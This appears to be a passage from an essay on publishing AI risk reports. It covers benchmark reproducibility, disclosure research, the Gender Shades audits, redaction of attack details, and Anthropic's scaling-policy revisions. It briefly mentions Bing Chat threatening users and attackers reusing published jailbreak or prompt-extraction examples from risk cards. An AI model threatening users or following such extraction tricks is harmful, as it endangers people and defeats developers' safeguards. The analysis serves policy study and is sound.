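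One of the paper's examples is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The claim is ambiguous because MATH exists in several versions. The tool traces the score to the MATH-500 version, as presented in a compilation by Artificial Analysis, and then to a category of advanced mathematics and a scoring rule of simple accuracy. If the score covers 500 problems, as the name suggests, the model got three wrong.

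A reader would need more than this to repeat the test, because the answer may depend on the wording of the instructions, the answer length the testers allowed, and a setting called temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary. Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none.

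Some of the blanks may be there only because the tool's sources missed a document in which the developer published the setting. The tool also provides rare evidence about fidelity. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings can produce different scores, so these differences do not mean that anyone lied, but a reader should not treat a single published score as a fixed property of the model.

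The GPT-5 example reports only a result about mathematical ability, but a claim about harm also involves a judgement of how much the result matters. Wan and colleagues quote such a claim from the model card for Meta's Llama 4. Meta estimated that training the model had caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, based on the electricity supply where the training happened. It then stated that it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy, and that emissions on a "market-based" measure were therefore zero.

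Each step of that claim depends on different evidence:

| Step | Meta's claim | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An estimate of emissions from training | The electricity used, or enough detail about the chips and running time to estimate it |
| Result | 1,999 tons | The emissions from each unit of local electricity |
| Judgement | Zero tons after counting clean energy | The energy contracts, and a reason to accept that they cancel the emissions |

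Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer had directly disclosed the energy used in a final training run. For other models, outsiders have to rely on estimates. The clean electricity contracts are even harder to check, because the model card does not identify them. A reader who had every contract might still doubt that buying clean electricity in one place cancels the effect of using coal power in another. More documentation would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what to count.

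Meta's two figures could both be accurate, but a reader who saw only the zero would get a very different impression from one who saw only the 1,999 tons. Meta published both, so readers can judge for themselves. It was also the only large American technology company in the index to disclose anything about the environmental impact of training.

Claims about dangerous capabilities are harder to check than claims about emissions. In the earlier example, testers extracted dangerous instructions in 3 of 1,000 attempts. If a company published that figure in a system card and called the risk low, a reader would want to know what the testers asked, how hard they tried, and whether a real attacker could also make 1,000 attempts. The company may have good reason to redact some of those details, and an independent auditor may be the only outsider who can see them. Everyone else has to trust both the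 company's figure and its judgement that the risk is low.

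## Whether publication leads anyone to fix a risk

Suppose the pharmacy chain publishes an honest report on its chatbot, with the 6 bad answers in 80 attempts on the first page. The chatbot is still as likely to recommend the ear drops as it was before. It will become safer only if readers give the chain a reason to change it, or if the chain expects them to and acts first. The argument for reporting therefore depends on premise 4, that some of the people who learn of a risk will act on it.

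Researchers have studied the effects of disclosure for decades in industries such as food, banking and chemicals. They have done much less of this research on language models, and the best evidence from AI is about programs that classify photographs of faces.

### The path from reader to developer

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, examined American laws that make companies and public bodies disclose facts about their products or conduct. They describe a six-part cycle. A law creates a disclosure system, which produces new information. Users notice and assess this information, then change what they do. The discloser notices and interprets the change, then responds.

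Disclosure rules may not achieve what lawmakers wanted. A nutrition label, for example, has no effect if shoppers go on choosing cookies by price and taste. If they use the label to choose cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, it has an effect but does little to prevent heart disease, which was one of its purposes. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a frank account of its model's faults might lose customers to a rival that never looked for faults in its own, which would leave those customers no safer.

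Fung and colleagues' best example of success is restaurant hygiene. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's score. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Fung and colleagues cite only one study, from 2003, for these results, so the example illustrates the cycle but is limited evidence that it works.

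| What has to happen | Restaurant grades | Published risks of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The reader notices the information | The grade is in the window | The report is on a developer's website |
| The reader understands it | A is better than C | A test score means little without the method |
| The reader acts on it | The diner eats somewhere else | The user may not have chosen the model |
| The discloser notices and understands | Fewer people come in after a C | Users leave for many reasons |
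| The discloser fixes the right thing | Staff clean the kitchen | Engineers may block only the published example |

People are unlikely to see a risk report when it could help them. Fung and colleagues argue that information changes behaviour only if it fits how people already make decisions, which means reaching them at the right time and place and in a form they can take in quickly. A parent asking a pharmacy's chatbot about an ear infection is unlikely to see the system card for the underlying model, because it is on the website of a company she may never have heard of.

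A reader might not understand a system card. Fung and colleagues wrote that most American shoppers did not understand the words "protein", "carbohydrate" or "calorie" on a food label, and a failure rate from a safety test is no easier to interpret.

Readers who do understand may have no way to act. American employers must label hazardous substances in the workplace, but the labels have had little impact, partly because workers cannot easily change jobs or working conditions. The parent cannot replace the pharmacy's model either. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with disclosures about training data. If every developer trains on as much of the internet as possible, a customer who dislikes the practice has no alternative.

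For some of the gravest risks, the people in danger are not customers. If a chatbot helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the patients have no subscription to cancel, and the criminal has no reason to cancel his. Restaurant grades, by contrast, create commercial pressure because the people who read them are the ones who might get food poisoning.

The developer then has to work out why readers acted as they did. A company that loses subscribers over a reported risk may blame its prices or a competitor's new model. Fung and colleagues point out that chemical companies may not realise from bad publicity that their neighbours are mainly worried about carcinogens. They also note that carmakers cannot respond quickly to a poor safety rating, because designing a car takes three to four years. Language model developers can often respond faster, by changing a filter or a model's instructions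 within days.

A quick fix may be too narrow. If the pharmacy's report quotes the question about homeopathic drops, the engineers could block only that question, and the chatbot could still recommend a herbal remedy for the same infection.

Specialist readers can help with several of these problems. Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and non-profits, who can turn complex documents into advice consumers can use. Business customers can also pressure developers. Unlike a parent, the pharmacy chain could read the model developer's system card before signing a contract and demand changes.

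But these readers need a reason to stay involved. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003) observed in a companion paper with the same main title, *The Political Economy of Transparency*, that the benefits of disclosure are often spread among many consumers, investors, employees and residents, who rarely organise to support or oversee the system. A company that wants to weaken a disclosure rule has much more at stake than any one of them.

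Disclosure can also prompt improvements before anything is published. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Managers who know that an embarrassing figure will soon be published may decide to improve it first. Readers might then find nothing alarming in the document and conclude that publication was pointless, even though the prospect of it led to the improvement.

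### The Gender Shades audits

The closest test of this in AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that grew out of Buolamwini's master's thesis. She began the project at MIT in 2016 after her own struggles with face detection systems, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The audit tested gender classification programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. These three programs, which Gebru and colleagues cited in their case for datasheets, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

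The auditors assembled photographs of members of parliament, 46.4% of whom had darker skin. Some commonly used test sets had as few as 5.4%, so a program could score well on them while failing badly on darker faces.

The auditors borrowed their publication procedure from computer security. In December 2017, they sent the companies a version of the paper with the company names removed and told them when the results would become public. In February 2018, they published the results with the companies named, and the *New York Times* covered the story.

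*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the three companies named in the first audit and on two it had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows each company's overall error rate and the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

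| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while their already very low error rates for lighter-skinned men hardly changed. In August 2018, Amazon's program still misclassified almost a third of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

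The comparison has a serious weakness as evidence that naming companies works. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also did not assign companies to the two groups at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. The results also leave out any face that a program failed to detect, so a program that missed many darker-skinned faces could appear more accurate than it was.

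Other evidence makes a causal link more plausible. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the software improved most for the group the audit had highlighted. The companies would have been improving their software anyway, but routine improvement explains this pattern less well.

*Saving Face* (2020), a later paper on auditing facial recognition, describes a near-repeat of the experiment. Amazon also released an updated program after the second audit named it. On a different set of photographs, companies that had previously been audited again had smaller gaps between groups than those that had not, so the improvements were not limited to the original photographs.

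The improvements may have been limited to the original task. Microsoft and Amazon both had their smallest gaps in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. *Saving Face* suggests that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what auditors measure. Guessing gender is also a less important use of this technology than identifying a suspect. In a separate US government study of 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

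The dates suggest that private notice also mattered. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the unpublished paper and two weeks after the newspaper article, which was probably too little time to do all the work. But IBM also knew that publication was coming, so its quick response does not show that a private warning alone would have been enough. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months and released their new versions a day apart.

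Raji and Buolamwini think naming several companies at once made them compete, because none wanted to be the only one still at fault. This is plausible, although their study did not measure sales or customers' opinions. If they are right, the companies responded to each other and to the press, and disclosure can work even if ordinary users never read the report.

The fix reduced one harm but created a privacy problem. IBM compiled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs that people had uploaded to the website Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but the people in them had not agreed to help train facial recognition software.

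Sometimes a company responds to a published fault by removing the feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a program that Twitter used to crop photographs for its timeline. Independent researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the program was more likely to favour white faces. The company acknowledged the problem publicly and stopped using the program for most image previews.

None of these programs was a language model. A similar study of language models would need to test several, publicly name only some of them, and then retest them all. No such study appears to have been published by late 2026. The Transparency Index repeatedly scores many of the same companies, but it measures what they disclose, not how their models behave. The nearest case is Bing Chat, which Microsoft patched after users complained publicly about its threats. Without a comparison company, nobody can tell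 how much Microsoft would have done without the publicity.

Some faults of language models resemble those measured in Gender Shades. An auditor could measure how often ten chatbots recommend quack medicine, publish a ranking, and repeat the test with new questions six months later. The results would be easy to understand, and no company would want to come last. Other faults are less suited to this kind of audit. The auditors of face programs had a correct answer for every photograph, whereas experts may disagree about whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. The face programs also became more accurate overall when companies reduced the gaps between groups, but a chatbot that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones, which gives its developer a reason to hesitate before making the change.

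### Disclosure laws in other industries

In their 2004 paper, Fung and colleagues described three American disclosure systems as highly effective: restaurant grades, companies' financial reports to investors, and banks' reports on mortgage lending.

The mortgage reports are especially relevant to AI because their most important readers were advocacy groups and regulators rather than ordinary customers. Under a 1975 law that Congress strengthened in 1989, banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and to negotiate with them. Regulators consulted the figures when a bank applied to merge with another. Researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending to local communities before applying to merge, and that minority groups' access to mortgages improved during the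 1990s.

It is difficult to say how much of this was due to publication. A bank that wanted to merge had a strong reason to please its regulator, and the regulator could have demanded the figures privately. But publication gave the advocacy groups figures they could use in negotiations. A system card would put similar pressure on the developer if a bad result could delay a model's release or lose it a large contract.

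Disclosure did much less for hospital safety. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. It recommended publishing serious errors so that hospitals would compete to reduce them. Fung and colleagues found that, as of 2004, the resulting state systems had been ineffective, for three reasons. Distinguishing an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took expert judgement. Most patients ignored the published information and relied on their doctors, families and friends, and many had little choice of hospital. Errors tended to happen with few people present, so regulators could hardly enforce honest reporting.

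All three problems can arise with a chatbot. When it gives bad medical advice, the only person who sees the advice may be a user who does not know it is wrong. The developer may never hear about the error, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the developer had left it out of a report.

The results for pollution were mixed. American factories have to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Fung and colleagues concluded that disclosure led manufacturers to reduce their overall releases. But some may have switched to chemicals they didn't have to report, which were perhaps more toxic, and others changed only the reported figures, for example by estimating their releases in a new way. Journalists also treated pounds of pollution as a measure of danger, which encouraged managers to cut the total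 weight of the chemicals rather than the risk they posed.

A fall in the reported figures could therefore mean that the air is cleaner or that the figures were calculated differently. Somebody would have to measure the pollution independently to find out which. An AI developer could likewise halve its published rate of dangerous answers by training the model better, by choosing easier test questions, or by narrowing its definition of "dangerous". Only better training would reduce any risk, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the cause without testing the model themselves.

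Shen and colleagues think food labels, which writers on AI transparency often cite as a model, show how badly disclosure can go without enforcement. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled foods at random and found that 48% of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

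Labels can also become less useful when companies disclose too much. After the US required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that companies were less likely to face a penalty for reporting sesame unnecessarily than for leaving it out. AI developers have a similar incentive to warn that a model "may generate harmful content", which is nearly always true and doesn't commit them to anything. Many model cards already include this warning.

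These judgements depend on the quality of the studies behind them. Fung and colleagues said that relatively few researchers had rigorously evaluated disclosure policies, and that many studies examined just one part of the cycle, such as whether users understood the information. Economists had 80 years of company accounts to study, but Leuz and Wysocki (2016), who reviewed research on financial reporting rules, still emphasised how difficult it is to measure disclosure and the costs and benefits of regulating it.

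The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more critical of disclosure laws. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that most people neither understand the mass of information these laws require nor find it useful. Shen and colleagues cite their work and give the example of US home loans, which come with 50 disclosure forms. A borrower might read one but is unlikely to absorb all 50, so the forms do not stop predatory lending. Full disclosure of the data behind AI models would overwhelm consumers in the same way.

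This is a strong argument against expecting consumers to protect themselves by reading system cards, but a weaker one against using disclosure to make companies improve. Craswell's *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that the test of a disclosure's success should depend on whether its aims are static or dynamic. A static aim is to help people choose among existing products, while a dynamic aim is to give sellers a reason to make better ones. A restaurant might clean its kitchen because one customer in ten looks at the hygiene grades, and the other nine would also benefit. Premise 4 has a dynamic aim, so it does not need most users to read anything. It does need enough readers whose reactions matter to the developer, and the hospital reports did not have enough readers who mattered to the hospitals.

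Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) were more moderate in *Full Disclosure*, concluding from 18 disclosure policies that such policies were "frequently ineffective or counterproductive" but could succeed under the right conditions. The American Prospect's *sunlight solution*, a review of the book, lists several of these conditions. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the risk, and disclosure must be able to correct it. People must be able to agree on how to measure performance. Readers must be willing and able to make better choices.

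AI meets the first condition only in part. Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, and disclosure can narrow that gap, but it cannot reveal a danger the developer has not found. The second condition holds for some faults, such as unequal error rates or recommendations of quack medicine. It does not yet hold for many catastrophic risks, because experts disagree about what the test results mean. Companies that buy models in bulk, journalists and researchers can meet the third condition, but parents using a pharmacy's website generally cannot.

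Publication should therefore be most effective against common, easily measured faults that embarrass developers or worry their large customers, and least effective against rare disasters that would mainly hurt people with no connection to the product. For those risks, someone other than a customer has to read the report and have the power to act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that transparency does not by itself guarantee redress, and recommends a concrete plan for analysing the information and using it in later decisions.

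### When attackers read the report

Publication can also help people exploit a risk. Derczynski and colleagues recognise that malicious users could work backwards from the examples in any account of a model's failures and produce harmful text on a large scale. Their two safeguards are to leave the model's name off each card and to provide only a small, illustrative set of prompts and replies.

These safeguards take little effort but are fairly weak. An attacker who finds a prompt on an anonymous card can try it on every popular chatbot in a few minutes. A short list of examples is less convenient for attackers than a long one, but a single example may reveal the technique. Attackers can also rephrase the sample prompts, as assessors do.

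How much a card helps an attacker depends on what is already public. The card on prompt extraction describes a trick that someone had posted on Twitter, so it gave attackers very little help. A card describing a new way to get weapons instructions from a model would be much more dangerous, and leaving out the name of the model would hardly make it safe.

Anonymity also reduces the pressure on developers to fix a risk. Gender Shades put pressure on IBM, Microsoft and Face++ because it named them. A risk card that does not identify a model embarrasses no developer, and customers cannot use it to decide which product to avoid. Assessors could partly avoid this problem by writing a public card that describes the risk in general terms and a separate report that names the product and gives its failure rate, but leaves out the prompts that caused the failures.

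Another option is to delay publication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends telling the people who can fix a specific vulnerability before disclosing its details more widely. It rejects the idea that secrecy can keep AI systems secure, and argues from experience in computer security that coordinated disclosure of flaws can make systems and users safer. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog first, and the Gender Shades auditors notified companies before naming them.

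Advance notice helps only if somebody can fix the problem. JFrog could patch Artifactory, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies already downloaded. A developer may also have no reliable way to stop a model from responding to cleverly worded requests. If the details stay secret until there is a complete fix, they may stay secret forever, and users who could have taken precautions will not know to do so.

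Partnership on AI, a group that includes technology companies and non-profits, discusses the same tension in its guide to documenting AI systems. Developers fear that describing how they built a system will expose its weak points to hackers, but the description may also help other organisations protect their own systems. The group recommends a detailed version for colleagues and a less sensitive one for the public. It also warns that companies could use trade secrets as a "blanket excuse" for hiding information the public ought to have.

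A third, unredacted version could go to regulators, as Casper and colleagues propose, or to independent reviewers, as Anthropic intends for its Risk Reports. Someone outside the company could then check its reasoning, and most attackers still would not see the attack instructions.

But the people who receive the unredacted report must be able to evaluate it. Shen and colleagues say that government agencies have few if any AI experts. The American agencies that oversee food labels employ many scientists, yet still found it too costly to verify a significant number of products. An agency would gain little from an unredacted report if no one there could repeat a test or question its design.

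Redaction also withholds information from the people who have been best at finding faults. Buolamwini was a graduate student when she began Gender Shades, and no regulator had asked her to do it. She and Gebru could test the face programs because anyone could pay to use them. Outsiders can still test a public chatbot without the developer's documents, but they cannot repeat tests of an unreleased model or of a version without its usual safeguards. The developer usually decides what outsiders can read about those tests.

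A careful developer can withhold dangerous details and still let outsiders judge whether its testers tried hard enough, although outsiders could not repeat the test. If testers obtain dangerous instructions in 3 of 1,000 attempts, the public report could omit the successful prompts and the model's replies but state what kind of information the testers wanted, how skilled they were, how long they worked and which safeguards were on. It could also mark and explain every redaction, and an independent reviewer could state publicly whether any of the missing material would change the conclusion.

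The method is often more important to an outside reader than the dangerous details. After Gender Shades, IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini's second audit found 16.97%. They also found that IBM had counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident of its answer. If IBM had kept that threshold secret, readers would have had no way to tell why the two figures differed so much.

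## Whether reporting takes the place of mitigation

Suppose the pharmacy chain publishes its report on the chatbot and then leaves the chatbot as it is. The report made customers less safe only if the chain would otherwise have fixed the chatbot. A critic could say that the report took the place of a repair, since managers can now point to it when asked what they are doing about the ear drops, but the chain might have done nothing anyway.

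The substitution objection holds that reporting takes the place of mitigation often enough to matter. It denies premise 5, that reporting displaces less mitigation than it brings about, and it could be right for several reasons. Staff may feel that a finished document has dealt with the risk. A company may adopt reporting procedures mainly to satisfy outsiders. Once it has warned its customers, it may feel entitled to take more chances with them. Writing reports may also use up time that engineers would have spent on repairs. These problems need separate treatment because fixing one can make another worse. For example, a longer form with more probing questions is harder to fill in without thinking, but it also takes more time away from repairs.

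### The finished document

Derczynski and colleagues warned that developers might treat reporting as a formality and feel relieved of responsibility, but they gave no evidence that this happens. A well-known example of the problem comes from military aviation.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had already drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and did not deal with the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft.

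Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the hazard and prevented the accident. The inquiry therefore gives some support to each side. The careless safety case reassured officials who might otherwise have worried about an ageing aircraft, but careful reporting would have led to a repair. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such documents but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he suggested calling them "risk cases".

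A system card could reassure people in the same way. A manager who sees 40 pages of test results may assume that somebody has dealt with the failures, when the testers have only recorded them. Before approving a report, the manager could ask which faults the team has fixed since the last report. This takes a few minutes and should catch the worst box-ticking, though it would not reveal a fault nobody had looked for.

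### Procedures adopted for show

Organisations can also adopt a procedure mainly because outsiders expect it. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described how the spread of auditing changed the organisations that auditors inspected. Auditors often cannot judge the quality of the work, so they check whether management has a system for controlling it. This gives an organisation a reason to build a system that is easy to inspect. The organisation may keep that system separate from its real work, so that the audit changes little, or it may rearrange the work around what auditors can check.

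The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law didn't make clear what employers had to do, so companies created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. Judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Courts could make the same mistake with AI developers' risk documents. Casper and colleagues want judges to be able to compare these documents, but comparing them would encourage developers to take care only if judges also considered what each developer had done about its risks.

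Recent studies of government disclosures suggest that reporting on AI can start to take the place of mitigation. In November 2025, Canada published a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The entries describe what the systems can do and how much work they should save, but rarely explain how staff learn to use them or recognise the systems' mistakes. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

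Fuzzy Search, one of the border agency's tools, uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used in processing visa applications, is not listed under that name. Das and colleagues warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise".

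Canada also requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools that found published government assessments for only 4% of them. A register that lists hundreds of systems may suggest thorough oversight, even though the public can read very few of the assessments that would show whether the oversight is good.

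Australia requires most federal bodies to publish a statement about their use of AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched for statements from 173 bodies in November 2025 and found 101. All 101 discussed compliance with regulations, in about eight passages on average. Only 41% defined AI, and about a quarter did not discuss effects on the public.

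Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often promised that a human would make the final decision, but they generally didn't say how staff reviewed the AI's output or how often they overruled it. Agencies also left systems that follow fixed rules out of their disclosures. Pan and colleagues point out that a model can learn its rules from data and then apply them mechanically, so a system could keep the faults of its training data and still go undisclosed.

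They conclude that this kind of transparency "cannot substitute for system-level assurance mechanisms", but they do not call the Australian scheme a failure. The statements show who is responsible for AI at each agency, which is reasonable for a government to publish. But readers may mistake the statements for evidence that the systems work.

Both studies examined documents, not the agencies' work. An agency with a vague entry may train its staff very well, and an agency without safeguards may have had none before it wrote anything. The studies are good evidence that documents can focus on compliance at the expense of the risks, but they do not show that any agency did less about its risks as a result. Lack of time is also unlikely to explain any neglect of the risks in Australia, where the median statement was only 498 words.

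Procedures adopted for show can also become useful. Edelman recognised that a symbolic office might have real effects. For example, a safety officer appointed to impress regulators may take the job seriously and ask why the company hasn't fixed its chatbot.

### A warning that frees the adviser

Disclosure could also make the discloser behave worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants estimated the value of the coins in each of several jars after a brief look from a distance. Others, who could examine the jars more closely, acted as advisers and suggested a figure to the estimators.

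In one version of the experiment, advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. In another, they earned more when the estimates were high, and the estimators did not know this. The third version was the same as the second, except that the experimenters told the estimators how the advisers were paid.

Advisers with a reason to exaggerate suggested higher figures than those with a reason to be accurate, and they exaggerated most when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and may also feel that someone who has had fair warning has no right to complain.

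An AI developer could similarly warn users that a model may give false medical advice, then feel that anyone who follows the advice has accepted the risk. But the experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the advisers disclosed a conflict of interest rather than a product fault, and they had no reputation to protect from one customer to the next. They also could not remove the conflict, whereas a developer can often reduce a fault.

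That difference may be important. In a later experiment, published in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore encourage a developer to fix a fault that is cheap to fix, but to settle for a warning when the fault is expensive or hard to remove. A developer also finds it harder to feel absolved when somebody else makes the disclosure. Gender Shades published the error rates of programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, so the companies could take no credit for honesty, and all three improved their programs.

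Readers may relax as well. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account, including that it can leave individuals with the burden of protecting themselves. A government that requires system cards might decide that the public can now protect itself and put off stricter rules, which would leave the parent with the sick child responsible for reading the system card.

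Ananny and Crawford's paper is theoretical, and most of the limits it describes are reasons why transparency may not be enough, which is different from saying that it displaces other measures. Reporting could fail to reduce a risk by itself without leading developers to drop the measures that do.

### A team with 100 days

The staff time that reporting takes away from repairs is easier to calculate. Suppose a safety team has 100 working days before a release, and each repair takes 10. A report takes 20 days, including the testing behind it, and reveals two new risks. If the team already knows of *k* risks, it can make min(*k*, 10) repairs without the report and min(*k* + 2, 8) with it, where "min" means the smaller number.

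| Risks known beforehand | Repairs without a report | Repairs with a report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

A team with 100 days that knows of 6 risks can repair them all in 60. If it spends 20 days on a report that reveals two more risks, it still has time to repair those too. A team that knows of 12 risks doesn't have time to repair them all even without a report, so spending 20 days on one means two fewer repairs. Reporting therefore leads to more repairs when a team has time to spare but knows of too few risks, and to fewer when it lacks the time to repair the risks it already knows about.

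The value of a report depends on how severe the risks are as well as how many the team can repair. Suppose each of the 12 known risks would injure one person a year. Without a report, the team repairs 10 of them and prevents 10 injuries. If each of the two new risks would injure five people a year, the team with a report can repair both of them and six of the old ones, which prevents 16 injuries. In this example, the team prevents more injuries with the report than without it if each new risk is more than twice as bad as an old one. A report could also help without revealing any new risks, by showing that a known one is much more serious than the team thought.

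The 20 days cover both testing and writing. If testing takes 15 of them, a team that kept its results private would save only five days, or half the time one repair takes. A busy team might therefore do better to test less often, or only where it expects serious problems, than to test as usual and publish nothing.

Anthropic found that a strict timetable could harm the quality of testing. Its first policy called for evaluations every three months. In its first-year review, Anthropic admitted finishing one round three days late and said the delay had produced better evaluations. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

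Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision of the policy, warns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that safety-minded staff often do much of the work such policies create, which can take them away from more important problems. People may also follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose if the required safeguards seem unreasonable. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements. However, that neglect resulted from choosing the wrong mitigation rather than from writing about it.

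In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report explaining its safeguards against the misuse of its models for weapons. Karnofsky, who helped write it, says that gathering the information in one place helped the company see its biggest weaknesses much more clearly. He recalls that when colleagues later wanted to relax a safeguard, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is one person's recollection of his own work, but it describes reporting as a pressure on staff to keep safeguards rather than a substitute for them.

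### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise about mitigation and took on new reporting duties in the same document. This makes its policy the most relevant real example in AI of how reporting may take the place of mitigation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The policy specified which capabilities required which sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes security against model theft by criminals and most other attackers without state backing. The policy stated that "we will pause training" if a new model matched the capabilities of one that needed this security and the company did not yet have it in place.

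Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explained that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

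| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Use equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models | A commitment to delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all comparable competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Competitors with weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic promises a smaller set of safeguards whatever others do |
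| Public documents | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards at release | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals |
| Outside review | A roughly annual check on whether the company followed its procedures | The same check, and a review of Risk Reports in some circumstances |

The Roadmap lists planned safety improvements, and Anthropic publicly reports whether it achieves them. The company describes these plans as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

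Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and defends it on its merits. He argues that the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

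People generally understood the next set of safeguards in the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough. Anthropic's leaders thought models could reasonably reach that point within two years. Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to build that protection so quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

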